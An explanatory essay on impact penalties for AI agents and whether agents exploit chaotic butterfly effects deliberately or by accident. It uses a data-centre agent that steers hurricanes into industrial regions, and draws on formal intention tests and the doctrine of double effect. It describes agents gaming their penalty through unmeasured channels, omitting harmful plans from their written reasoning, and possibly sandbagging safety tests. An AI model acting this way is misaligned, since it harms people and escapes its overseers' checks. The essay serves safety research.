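# Whether impact-penalized AI agents exploit butterfly effects on purpose or by accident

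## Impact penalties and the amplification of small actions

An impact penalty is a term in an AI agent's objective that lowers the agent's score in proportion to how much its actions change the world. AI safety researchers have worked on such penalties since about 2015, hoping to make agents careful without first teaching them everything people value. An agent given a task such as moving a box or cooling a building would score higher if it did the task with less disturbance. But in some physical systems, especially the weather, a tiny disturbance grows into a huge one, so even a very careful agent ends up changing a great deal. The agent might cause this growth unknowingly or use it on purpose.

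### Why designers penalize impact

Impact penalties are meant to protect the things an agent's objective leaves out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot rewarded only for carrying a box across a room, with a vase of water on the shortest path. The robot will probably knock the vase over, because the direct route is quicker and breaking the vase doesn't affect the reward. A designer could add a penalty for breaking it, but the room also has electrical sockets and walls, and nobody can list everything an agent might damage in a large environment. An objective that covers one aspect of the world amounts to indifference about the rest, and an agent that optimizes hard will sacrifice any amount of what it is indifferent to for a small gain on the task. Amodei and colleagues also expected unlisted changes to be harmful on average, because the present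 state of the world may already reflect what people want.

Hence the idea of penalizing change as such. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote the objective as

U = u − μR

The agent maximizes U. The task utility u measures how well it did the job, the penalty R grows with its impact on the world, and the weight μ sets how much task utility it takes to offset one unit of R. In an example with invented numbers, the robot disturbs the room a little by carrying the box (R = 0.1), breaking the vase adds 0.5 to R, and taking the detour lowers u by 0.02.

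| Option | u | R | U at μ = 0.02 | U at μ = 0.1 | U at μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through the vase | 1.00 | 0.6 | 0.988 | 0.94 | −5.00 |
| Around the vase | 0.98 | 0.1 | 0.978 | 0.97 | −0.02 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a penalty weight μ of 0.02, the robot still breaks the vase. At 0.1 it walks around the vase, and at 10 it stands still, because the penalty for even moving the box exceeds the reward. Any μ between 0.04 and 9.8 gives the behaviour the designer wanted, but this range is wide only because the numbers are made up. Armstrong and Levinstein considered starting with an enormous μ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. They did not think this especially safe, because a designer could take a million steps through the zone where the agent does nothing, and the next step might skip the useful zone and land in the dangerous one. They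 also wanted u to be bounded and R to be unbounded, so that no task reward could outweigh the penalty for unlimited impact.

### Baselines and deviation measures

Almost all the difficulty is in defining R. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) splits this into two choices that a designer can make separately. One is the baseline, the world against which the penalty compares the actual one, and the other is the deviation measure, which turns the difference between the two worlds into a number.

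The obvious baseline, the state of the world when the agent started, works badly wherever other people are also doing things. Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Under two of the three deviation measures they tried, an agent with the starting-state baseline took the dish off the belt, because a customer eating sushi is an irreversible change from the starting state. Comparing with a world in which the agent never acts removes that incentive but creates an incentive for the agent to undo its own work. In a second environment, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt that would carry it over the edge. After collecting the reward, the agent put the vase back on the belt, because the vase breaks in the comparison world.

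A third option, stepwise inaction, compares each action with doing nothing at that one step. It avoids both problems but needs a model that runs the two worlds forward in time. A vase that the agent has just set down on a moving belt is still in one piece at the moment of comparison, and without a forecast the penalty for putting it there would be zero. (Delay of this kind matters a good deal for weather, where nearly all of an action's effect arrives late.)

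Armstrong and Levinstein used as their baseline a world in which the agent never turned on. To make that world possible, they imagined the start signal passing through an unstable gas with a tiny chance of blocking it. The agent can then estimate how probable various futures are if the signal got through and if it did not.

Every action changes everything after it, at least at the level of atoms, so the deviation measure describes the world by a very long list of broad variables and ignores the rest. Examples include air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io, and the closing value of the Shanghai stock exchange. The list was expected to need millions or billions of entries. R is the largest gap, over all combinations of values, between a combination's probability with the agent on and its probability with the agent off. This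 type of penalty, called a coarse-grained penalty, does not measure effects on anything outside the list or effects that its underlying model cannot predict.

Other designs measure what the agent could still achieve. Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals beside its real task and penalizes any action that changes how well it could pursue them. In the notation used above, the penalty for taking action a in state s is

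R(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where Qᵢ(s, a) is the total future reward the agent could collect on auxiliary goal i after taking a, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if the agent does nothing, and that breaking the vase cuts the first to 4. The penalty is 6/20, or 0.3. Gains count as well as losses, partly because an agent that dodges a shutdown has *increased* what it can achieve, and its designers want that to cost something. Relative reachability, the measure of Krakovna and colleagues, averages over all possible states how much harder each has become to reach from the present state than from the baseline, and ignores any that have become easier.

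These methods worked as their designers hoped in gridworlds, small simulated rooms of a few squares where an agent moves in four directions or waits. Turner and colleagues drew the auxiliary goals at random, and as few as five produced cautious behaviour in an environment where the agent could permanently wedge a crate into a corner. With the stepwise baseline, agents penalized using either relative reachability or attainable utility left the sushi on its conveyor belt and did not put the vase back on the belt after rescuing it.

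### Amplification and chaos

Pushing a crate in a gridworld moves it one square, so the effect stays about as large as the action. In much of the real world, a small difference in action can grow into a large difference in outcome, which is called amplification. Even ordinary actions can have this effect. Armstrong and Levinstein describe an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits and, partly for that reason, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. Armstrong and Levinstein argued that the breakfast should still count as low impact, since any number of trivial things could have swung an election that close. Daniel Filan was less sure. Filan's *test cases for impact regularisation methods*, a collection of situations for checking proposed penalties, includes the breakfast example and objects that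 an agent allowed to tip many close outcomes could put a lot of selection pressure on important features of the world.

The election amplifies because it sits near a tie. A chaotic system amplifies all the time. In such a system two nearly identical starting conditions drift apart at an exponential rate,

δ(t) = δ₀ · e^(λt)

where δ₀ is the initial difference, δ(t) is the difference after time t, and λ is the growth rate, which mathematicians call the Lyapunov exponent. When λ is positive, small differences blow up. Take a toy atmosphere in which differences double every two days, so that λ is about 0.35 per day, and let an agent's cooling fan warm one patch of air by a millionth of a degree. After ten days the two versions of the weather, with the fan and without, differ by 32 millionths of a degree, which no thermometer would pick up. After forty days they differ by a whole degree. Making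 the fan a thousand times gentler postpones this by only twenty days. The exponential law eventually stops applying, because the difference cannot outgrow the normal range of the weather, but by then the two versions have nothing to do with each other: one has a storm where the other has sunshine.

This is the butterfly effect. A chaotic channel is a route from action to outcome that runs through a chaotic system. The growth law gives the size of the difference but not its direction. The fan will certainly change where next season's storms go, but knowing this is not enough to predict where they will go.

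Chaotic changes in the weather affect nearly everything else. Naiff and Goel (2023) give the example of a person lifting a finger in *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field. The movement changes the weather, which delays someone's evening by a few seconds. The child conceived that night then has a different genetic makeup from the one who would otherwise have been born, which changes later history. Nobody holds the person who lifted the finger responsible for these effects. Naiff and Goel observe that when people talk informally about avoiding side effects, they usually mean effects that someone could to some extent have predicted.

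### The data centre and the hurricanes

One of Filan's test cases, adapted from an older example, combines an impact penalty with chaotic weather. An agent has the job of cooling a data centre on Earth, where almost any action perturbs the atmosphere enough to create hurricanes in some places and remove them from others, while the total number stays roughly the same. The agent can do nothing, cool the data centre normally, or engulf the industrial countries in hurricanes. Normal cooling produces, as a by-product, some hurricanes that strike uninhabited land of little economic value. Engulfing the industrial countries would destroy their capacity to emit greenhouse gases, which warm the Earth and make the data centre harder to cool.

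Filan's choice of uninhabited land is generous, since a real disturbance would push storms around whether or not people live underneath. The example works just as well if normal cooling scatters the storms at random, because the second and third options differ in whether the storms are aimed.

The designer wants the second option, normal cooling, but it is surprisingly hard to write an R that separates it from both doing nothing and aiming hurricanes. Suppose R measures how far the molecules of the atmosphere end up from where they would have been. Doing nothing scores zero, while normal cooling and aimed hurricanes both score the maximum, because either one rearranges the whole atmosphere within a season or so. The term μR is then the same for both, so the agent chooses between them on task utility alone, and aiming may well cool the data centre better. A large enough μ makes the agent do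 nothing, and any smaller μ has no influence on what it does to the weather. If R instead counts hurricanes worldwide, the count barely changes under any of the three options, so again the penalty doesn't discourage aiming. A penalty on changes in each country's industrial output would register the attack. But if its model were good enough to trace the stray storms caused by normal cooling, and some of them hit factories, it would penalize normal cooling too, and might push the agent back towards doing nothing.

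The older example comes from *Low impact*, a page on the AI alignment wiki Arbital by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject. It lists "chaotic permissiveness" as one foreseeable failure of a penalty on moving atoms. If influencing any butterfly will rearrange the whole atmosphere anyway, the penalty is the same wherever the atoms end up, so "you might as well have them end up somewhere you want". The agent might cause a hurricane in a chosen area, or destroy a target with lightning, without increasing its penalty. Yudkowsky expected the problem to appear late. A weak agent with a crude model of its surroundings would treat most of the world as untouched by most of its actions, and the penalty would work as intended. Once its model became good enough to include the chaos, every action would incur the maximum penalty, and by then the agent might be too capable for anyone to switch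 off.

Whether an agent would affect the weather on purpose became an explicit question in 2019, in an online exchange between Filan and Victoria Krakovna, the DeepMind researcher who led the work on relative reachability. Krakovna pointed out that AI systems, unlike humans, would be able to cause butterfly effects on purpose, and could channel their impact through these effects if the penalty did not cover them. Filan agreed and gave the hurricane case as an example. Humans can leave butterfly effects out of their idea of a side effect because no human can choose where a hurricane lands. The same exemption would let an agent that could choose pursue its task without penalty.

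Before this exchange, Armstrong and Levinstein had already distinguished "small inadvertent impacts" in a footnote from the larger deliberate ones that designers want to prevent, and they thought unpredictability would help separate the two. If an agent cannot forecast a chaotic variable, its estimate for that variable is about the same whether the agent is on or off, so the accidental effect drops out of R. This reasoning depends on the agent being unable to forecast the variable. Krakovna was concerned about an agent that can forecast it and whose penalty does not depend on where it sends the storm.

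## What makes an unpenalized effect deliberate or incidental

An agent that can forecast a storm isn't necessarily using the storm to achieve its objective. It may run its fans for the ordinary reason, predict that this will send a hurricane to some coast, and continue because its objective doesn't depend on that coast. Neither "deliberate" nor "accidental" seems to describe that hurricane correctly. Another agent might disturb the weather in a useful way because training rewarded the habit, without ever having had anything like a forecast. A designer therefore needs at least four labels to cover these cases, rather than just those two.

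### Four ways to cause the same hurricane

Suppose the agent cooling the data centre sets off a hurricane that closes an industrial region's factories, and the penalty doesn't register any of it.

In *deliberate exploitation*, the agent chooses an action because its unmeasured, amplified effect serves the goal. The agent picks a sequence of exhaust bursts because it predicts that they will bring the hurricane ashore, that the factories will close and that cooler air will follow.

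A *foreseen side effect* is one that the agent predicts but doesn't rely on. For example, the agent runs the fans normally for cooling and its weather model predicts the hurricane, but it would have run them the same way if the model had predicted clear skies.

An *incidental effect* is one that the agent didn't foresee and that didn't affect its choice. For example, the agent cools normally, and its weather model predicts nothing beyond tomorrow's temperature.

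*Learned exploitation without foresight* is harder to picture. Imagine that training took the agent through thousands of simulated summers, and that some peculiar rhythm of the fans happened to push storms towards factories. Scores were a little higher in those summers, so training reinforced the rhythm. The finished agent keeps to the rhythm and has no representation of storms at all. (Whether training could find such a rhythm in a truly chaotic atmosphere is a separate question.)

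A storm counts as deliberate only if the agent foresaw that particular storm. If the agent knows only that its fans will move some hurricanes somewhere, any storm that results is still incidental.

### Intending and foreseeing

Philosophers have long debated the line between using a harm and merely foreseeing it, mostly in connection with the doctrine of double effect. The doctrine says it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives a standard example, in which a terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's resolve, while a tactical bomber attacks a military target knowing that just as many civilians will die.

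*The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967) used Jeremy Bentham's terms for the distinction. People directly intend their ends and their means, and they obliquely intend whatever else they know will follow. *Morality and Consequences*, Bennett's 1980 Tanner Lectures, located the difference in the causal structure. Two bombers may kill people by the same steps, but they differ in whether the good result comes from the deaths or from something else. Similarly, an agent running a fan may start a hurricane with the same puff of warm air whether it means to or not. The hurricane is deliberate if the agent's plan needs something that happens after landfall.

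Lack of direct intention does not by itself excuse a harm. Foot describes merchants who sold poisonous oil for cooking, and imagines unemployed gravediggers who passed on the same oil to create work for themselves. Only the gravediggers needed anyone to die, but morality and the law would treat both groups as murderers. Whether a harm is directly intended is more useful for predicting what someone will do next. Foot compares the driver of a runaway tram, who steers towards one man to avoid five, with a judge who has an innocent man executed to calm a mob. The driver won't try to kill the man on the track if he escapes, but the judge must find another way to kill his victim if the hanging fails. Like the judge, an agent that relies on a hurricane has reason to try again if the storm veers out to sea.

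### Holding the effect fixed

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, turned the distinction into a calculation. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would not have taken the action had the action made no difference to that outcome. To check this, take the action a that the agent chose and some alternative a′, and give the alternative a gift: set the outcome O to whatever value it would have had under a. The agent intended to affect O if

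E[U | a] ≤ E[U | a′, with O as it would be under a]

where the expectations use the agent's own beliefs and U is its utility. Once the agent gets O for free, it has no further reason to prefer a. O can be a set of outcomes, because some actions have several motives, but it must be the smallest set that works. Otherwise anyone could add an irrelevant outcome to the set and count it as intended.

We can apply the test to the hurricane example with invented numbers. Normal cooling scores 0.90. The odd fan pattern that steers storms lowers the score by 0.02, but the factory closures raise it by 0.07, so aiming the hurricane scores 0.95. The table leaves out the impact penalty, which is the same for both options.

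| Held fixed as if the agent had aimed | Normal cooling | Aimed hurricanes | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | 0.95 | Aimed |
| Storm tracks | 0.97 | 0.95 | Normal |
| Factory closures | 0.97 | 0.95 | Normal |
| Deaths only | 0.90 | 0.95 | Aimed |

If the hurricanes were going to hit the factories anyway, the agent would cool normally and avoid the 0.02. So it intended the storm tracks, and also the closures, since they are a later step in the same plan.

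Another agent might be able to forecast the weather but not steer it. Normal cooling scores 0.90 and will send a hurricane to a populated coast, while a gentler fan schedule scores 0.87 and would spare the coast. If the hurricane were certain under the gentler schedule too, that schedule would still score 0.87 and the agent would still choose normal cooling, so the hurricane is a foreseen side effect.

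The hurricane can be incidental even when it helps the agent. Suppose the stray hurricane closes factories and adds 0.07, so that normal cooling scores 0.97. If the hurricane were guaranteed whichever schedule the agent chose, the gentler schedule would score 0.94. The agent would still choose normal cooling, so it didn't need the storm as a reason. But if the gentler schedule were worth 0.92 without the storm, the guarantee would raise it to 0.99 and the agent would switch. In this second case the agent intends the hurricane, even though it runs the same fans and causes the same hurricane, because without the storm's contribution it would have chosen the gentler schedule.

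*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) keeps this test but fixes a fault in the definition of intending a *particular* result that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner built on it. Their definition picks out the best result the agent thinks possible, even if the agent has no influence over it. In the paper's example, a recommendation algorithm scores well whenever a user falls asleep with the app running. The algorithm can't make anyone fall asleep, but under the older definition it intends the user to be asleep with the app running. The newer definition applies the test to each situation separately and counts only those in which the agent's choice made the difference. This matters for weather because natural hurricanes hit industrial coasts every year, and an agent can benefit from one without having caused it.

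### Control incentives

A diagram can show in advance which effects an agent could have a reason to use. Each arrow means "influences":

- fan settings → heat removed from the servers → score
- fan settings → storm tracks → factory output → outside air temperature → score
- storm tracks → deaths

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, defined an instrumental control incentive on diagrams of this kind. There is such an incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy and some decision d,

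E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

where U(X_d) is the score the agent would get if X alone responded as though the agent had decided d, while everything else followed its actual decision. For the aiming agent, let the storm tracks behave as they would under normal cooling but leave the fans in their odd pattern. The score falls from 0.95 to 0.88, so there is a control incentive on the storm tracks.

The diagram can also rule out a control incentive without any numbers, because a control incentive on X requires a chain of arrows from the decision through X to the score. Storm tracks, factory output and air temperature all lie on such a chain. Deaths do not, because no arrow leads from them to the score, so the definition treats them as a side effect however certain they are. Ward and colleagues proved that intention also requires such a chain.

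Finding a chain doesn't establish much, though. Outdoor temperature affects the cost of cooling almost anywhere, so this check would flag nearly every data centre on Earth. The definition also concerns what an *optimal* agent would gain from controlling X, and a real agent may be nowhere near clever enough to try. (Designers can use the same diagrams to remove incentives by cutting arrows.)

It also matters whether the diagram describes the world or the agent's model of it. In the incidental case, the arrow from fans to storm tracks exists in the world but is missing from the agent's model. Ward and colleagues proved that an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision causes that outcome in its own model, so this agent can't have intended to change the storm tracks. An agent that learned to exploit the effect without foresight is missing the same arrow, but its training ran through the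 real causal chain thousands of times and kept the behavior that worked.

### How the harm drops out

The last row of the table is an example of an old problem. The agent that sends hurricanes into cities needs only the factories to be idle. Holding the deaths fixed doesn't change its choice, so by this test it doesn't intend to kill anyone.

Foot thought this kind of reasoning ridiculous. In her example, a fat man is stuck in the exit of a cave, trapping a party of explorers behind him as floodwater rises. The explorers have dynamite, and they might argue that they don't want to kill him, only to blow him into small pieces. His death is clearly too close to the means to count as a side effect, but Foot asked what counts as close enough and gave no criterion. Delaney's *Two Cheers for "Closeness"* describes the general worry that an apparently intended harm can turn out to be an intended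 neutral effect accompanied by a foreseen harm. In Bennett's version, even the terror bomber needs the civilians only to look dead until the war is over.

The formal definitions have the same problem. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner tried theirs on a variant of the trolley problem in which the trolley stops only because it hits a man on a side track. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the death, whoever pulls the lever intends to hit the man but not to kill him. If the model has a single variable for the death, and the death stops the trolley, the same person intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the single variable suits someone who can't imagine the collision without the death. A more capable AI agent can presumably imagine more things separately, so by this standard it would intend fewer of the harms it causes.

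*Intentions, Foreseen Consequences and the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Hills, 2007) defends the ordinary distinction using Michael Bratman's theory, which treats intentions as parts of plans. Warren Quinn asked instead whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something that furthers its purpose, whether or not the harm itself is useful. Quinn's criterion would count the hurricane agent's harm as deliberate, because its plan needs the storm to strike those people's workplaces. But the criterion also reclassifies cases that defenders of double effect want to allow, such as killing in self-defence with overwhelming force. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no clear resolution has emerged.

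This problem is less serious for impact penalties. A narrow description of the agent's means can leave out the deaths but not the storm, because the storm connects the fans to the idle factories. The test may give no stable answer about whether the agent meant harm, but it can still show whether the agent used the chaotic channel, provided that the diagram includes the weather.

### Evidence that would separate the cases

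We have to infer an agent's beliefs and utilities, because a log of fan settings doesn't show them directly. Three kinds of evidence can help determine whether an unpenalized effect was deliberate or incidental, and in principle each case produces a different pattern across the three.

| Case | Do storms go where they help the task? | Does behaviour change once that stops paying? | Do storm tracks figure in the agent's reasoning? |
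|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate exploitation | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Foreseen side effect | Only by chance | No | Yes, as a forecast |
| Incidental effect | Only by chance | No | No |
| Learned exploitation without foresight | Usually | Only after retraining | No |

The direction of the effect is the easiest to observe. If one storm in ten would hit the industrial region by chance, a single hit is weak evidence that the effect was deliberate, while five hits out of five would happen by chance only once in 100,000 tries. Such a run is weaker evidence if 100,000 data centres are operating, because one of them would probably show it by chance. Chance matches between an outcome and a goal are a familiar problem in the philosophy of intention. In a case that Ward and colleagues discuss, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to murder him, loses control of the car from nerves, and kills a pedestrian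 who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he didn't intend to kill him that way.

The opposite error is also possible, because an agent with a mediocre forecast can intend to hit the factories and still miss. (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner observe that English speakers prefer "hopes" for long shots, as in "a person buying a lottery ticket hopes to win.") Human reviewers add another bias. Joshua Knobe's experiments found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it, so a storm that flattens a hospital may look more deliberate than one that flattens a forest, even when the evidence about the agent is the same.

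Changing the payoff is more informative because it approximates the formal test. An experimenter working in simulation could guarantee the factory closures, or make the factories stormproof, and see whether the agent changes how it runs the fans. Ward and colleagues give a purely behavioural definition: an agent intends an outcome if it changes its policy once that outcome is fixed. They prove that this agrees with the belief-based definition if the agent is optimal under every such change and switches policy only when the new one is strictly better.

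Trained systems often fall short of this. Ward and colleagues apply the definition to an agent trained on the video game CoinRun, where the coin always lay at the far right of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it carried on to the right-hand end. Training had rewarded getting the coin, but the agent did not intend to get it. An agent that had learned to exploit the weather would behave similarly. Its fans would keep their rhythm after the factories became stormproof, and an experimenter who stopped there would call the effect incidental. Continued training would eventually remove the rhythm, which would show that training had kept it because it increased the reward.

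An intervention can also change more than the experimenter intended. In a test by Ward and colleagues, the language model GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. More plausibly, the extra sentence made it recognise the text as bomb instructions, or made it prioritise harmlessness over helpfulness. Similarly, telling a cooling agent that the factories are now stormproof would also tell it that someone is thinking about storms.

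Habit can also make it harder to tell whether an effect is deliberate. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the open-weight language model GPT-OSS-20B move through small mazes described in text. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key in every run. When they removed the door, it still picked up the now-useless key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. The drop from 100% to 17% is good evidence that the model had mostly been fetching the key to open the door. But someone who saw only one run in which it picked up the useless key would have concluded the opposite, so the evidence has to be a change in rates over many runs.

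A failure to change may also come from inability. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues (2025) first measure a model's capabilities on subtasks, then measure its goal-directedness by how far it is willing to use them on a larger task. This distinguishes a cooling agent that forecasts well but ignores the weather from one that can't forecast at all. But Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with misaligned goals might act aligned, or fail a safety test on purpose, when that serves its goals. They also cite a 2025 proof by Bellot and colleagues that differences between an agent's model of the world and the world itself limit what anyone can infer about its goals from its behaviour. Such differences are likely when the agent has to model chaotic weather.

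The remaining evidence is the agent's reasoning, which many language models write out before acting. Sometimes this reasoning states the plan plainly. When Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana", and added that the user would say it only after "monkey", its written reasoning named "monkey" as the step to bring about first. A cooling agent whose notes mention storm tracks and factory closures would be just as easy to classify. But an agent could write only that it was "adjusting the exhaust schedule to lower intake temperature", which is true but leaves out the hurricane, much as the cave explorers left out the death. Not mentioning storms in its written reasoning is therefore only weak evidence that the agent didn't foresee them.

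Researchers can instead examine a model's internal activity with probes, small classifiers trained to read a quantity from the network's activations. In the maze experiments, probes recovered a rough map with the positions of the model and the goal, as well as several steps of planned movement. The activations held more of the map and the longer plan before the model reasoned in writing, and mostly the next move afterwards. If researchers applied a probe for storm tracks only at the moment before the fans changed speed, they might miss an earlier plan.

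A successful probe would show that the agent foresaw the storm, which would rule out the incidental case. It wouldn't show whether the storm was a means or a foreseen side effect, because the agent represents the storm in both cases, and a network can hold information it doesn't use. To find out whether the storm was a reason for the action, an experimenter would still have to change the storm's value to the agent and check whether the agent used the fans differently.

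## Incidental effects: amplification the agent does not foresee

A cooling agent may know that its fans will change next season's weather but have no idea how. Whether an impact penalty lowers its score for this depends on how the penalty computes the change. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong distinguished two methods. One is to forecast the world with the agent and the world without it, then take the difference between the forecasts. The other is to estimate directly how different the two worlds will be. Both methods give the same result for a vase on the floor, but for a hurricane the agent can't foresee, the first gives almost no difference and the second gives a large one.

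### Ten coasts

Suppose a hurricane will hit one of ten coasts. If the agent stays idle, each coast has a 0.1 chance of being hit. If the agent runs its fans, the storm will take another track, but the agent can't tell which, so its forecast is again 0.1 for every coast. A *forecast comparison* subtracts 0.1 from 0.1 for each coast and gives R = 0.

An *expected-change* estimate starts from the coast that the storm would have hit without the agent. Whichever coast that is, the disturbed storm has a 0.1 chance of hitting it anyway and a 0.9 chance of landing elsewhere, so R = 0.9. The agent only needs to know that the weather is chaotic to work this out without a forecast of the storm.

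If the coasts have unequal chances p₁, p₂ and so on, the expected change for one storm is

R = 1 − Σᵢ pᵢ²

The figure approaches 1 as the number of storms increases. With ten independent storms, the chance that all of them hit the same coasts in both worlds is one in ten billion.

Besides idling and running its fans, the agent can now flush its warm waste water into a river, which saves a little money and certainly kills the fish. There are ten storms. R ranges from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap).

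| Option | u | R, forecast comparison | U at μ = 0.5 | R, expected change | U at μ = 0.5 | U at μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run the fans | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.40 | −1.10 |
| Run the fans and flush the river | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.42 | −1.08 |

With forecast comparison, any weight above 0.02 makes the agent run its fans and leave the river alone. No weight has this effect with expected change. At 0.5 the agent kills the fish, because the storms have already pushed R to its maximum and killing the fish adds nothing to it, and at 2 the agent stays idle. One of Filan's cases in *test cases for impact regularisation methods* has the same structure on a larger scale. The agent can cool its data centre by causing an ice age, which displaces the molecules of the atmosphere no more than ordinary cooling does. But an ice age changes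 average temperatures, so a comparison of temperature forecasts would detect it.

Armstrong and Levinstein's main formula compares forecasts, but it uses the largest gap in probability for any single combination of values. The table instead adds up the gaps and halves the total to keep it between 0 and 1. The choice matters when the list includes unpredictable weather. If each of ten storms is equally likely to hit any of ten coasts, there are ten billion combinations, each with a probability of one in ten billion. Even the certain death of the fish can't change the probability of any one combination by more than that, so the largest gap is practically zero and the agent flushes the river. Armstrong and Levinstein allowed for "softer" versions of their formula, and adding up the gaps avoids this problem.

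Armstrong and Levinstein also proposed an expected-change estimate, which treats an AI as low impact if nobody could later detect that it had ever run. They compare the AI to a possible inhabitant of 19th-century London, whose impact was presumably low if today's evidence doesn't tell us whether they existed. The AI estimates how different the futures with and without it would look to an ideal forecaster with unlimited computing power. Armstrong and Levinstein conceded that such a forecaster might detect any AI, however careful, so they suggested measuring how large a random sample of the future it would need before the odds reached ten to one. This doesn't help much with weather, because a forecaster that knew today's atmosphere exactly could work out where every storm would go in both futures, and one or two landfalls would usually show whether the AI had run.

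### The inaction problem

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes an agent whose penalty measures actual changes. In a chaotic environment, any action takes the world far from the baseline. The stepwise baseline doesn't help, because the actual and comparison worlds diverge within a single step. The agent does nothing unless the penalty's weight is small, and then the penalty can't prevent harmful side effects because it can't distinguish them from chaotic changes.

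How much this matters depends on which actions set off chaotic effects. Lindner and colleagues observe that a penalty that stops a robot from firing its onboard weapons rarely interferes with its tasks, since few of them call for weapons. But the atmosphere is also sensitive to ordinary movement, which an agent needs for almost any task.

The problem is hard to notice in gridworlds. When a gridworld is small and deterministic and the agent models it perfectly, each forecast puts all its probability on one outcome, so forecast comparison and expected change give the same number. The problem also grows with the agent's ability. Lindner and colleagues expect the incentive to do nothing to be most apparent in agents that can predict consequences in detail, for instance with a powerful physics engine. They advise against making agents worse at prediction, because agents need to predict side effects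 to avoid them.

Broad variables don't solve the problem by themselves either. The atmosphere is just as sensitive when the penalty ignores its molecules, and the effects still appear in the broad variables, as rain or a storm. An advanced system might also benefit from changing its own representation of the world, and its designers would then no longer control how broad the variables are. Lindner and colleagues would rely on the deviation measure to distinguish a harmless change in the weather from a hurricane. But that requires some notion of which changes are bad, and designers turned to impact penalties partly to avoid having to supply one.

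Forecast comparison avoids the inaction problem by not penalizing unpredictable effects. This is why Armstrong and Levinstein thought unpredictability would help separate inadvertent impacts from deliberate ones. It does help, but it separates predictable effects from unpredictable ones, which isn't quite the same distinction. An agent that foresees a hurricane and has no use for it receives the same penalty as one that deliberately steers the hurricane to the same coast. A designer may accept this, since the damage is the same. But if an agent learned in training to act in a way that steers storms, without representing storms, it receives no penalty, because its forecasts are the same for every coast.

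### Do unpredictable effects matter?

Armstrong and Levinstein also made the stronger claim that if a chaotic and unpredictable process absorbs the difference an action makes, the action "certainly has a low impact". But if the action leads to a hurricane that hits a populated coast, its impact is arguably high, even if nobody could have predicted it. Philosophers have argued over much the same question about human actions, most of whose consequences nobody can foresee.

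In 2000 James Lenman used these consequences to argue against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* sets out the argument. Many actions affect which people will later exist, and those people's lives have further effects without end, so an action's foreseeable consequences are a tiny fraction of its actual ones. If actual consequences decide what is right, we can hardly ever tell whether an action was right. On this view, we couldn't judge even Hitler's decision to start the Holocaust, because it altered who was born afterwards on an enormous scale. But we can tell that it was wrong, so Lenman concluded that consequentialism is false.

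Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, accepts that the unforeseeable effects are large, and denies that they fade with time or that the good and bad ones cancel out. They don't fade because even a short delay can change who is born. To see why they don't cancel out, suppose an agent's fans alter 100 storms, and each altered storm is equally likely to kill one more person or one fewer. The average result is zero, but the net change is typically about eight lives in one direction or the other, and it is exactly zero only 8% of the time. Its typical size grows with the square root of the number of storms.

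The effects do cancel in expectation. Let V₁ and V₂ be the values of two unforeseeable outcomes. Perhaps acting leads to the first and not acting to the second, or perhaps it is the other way round. If we have no reason to favour either pairing, both have the same probability p, and the contribution to the case for acting is

p(V₁ − V₂) + p(V₂ − V₁) = 0

The decision then depends only on the foreseeable effects. Forecast comparison gives zero for the ten coasts by the same reasoning. The online essay *Consequentialism and cluelessness* gives a simpler version of the reply to Lenman, that consequences we know nothing about give us no reason for or against any option, so the choice depends on the reasons we can see.

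Lenman objected that this relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. The principle contradicts itself when applied without restriction. If we know only that a book's cover has a single colour, dividing the possibilities into "red" and "not red" gives red a probability of one half, while dividing them into twelve colours gives it one twelfth. Greaves replies that some restricted version must still be right, since medical statistics depends on something like it. The principle also seems safe to apply to unforeseeable effects, because for any story in which helping an old lady across the road leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an exact and equally plausible counterpart in which *not* helping her does.

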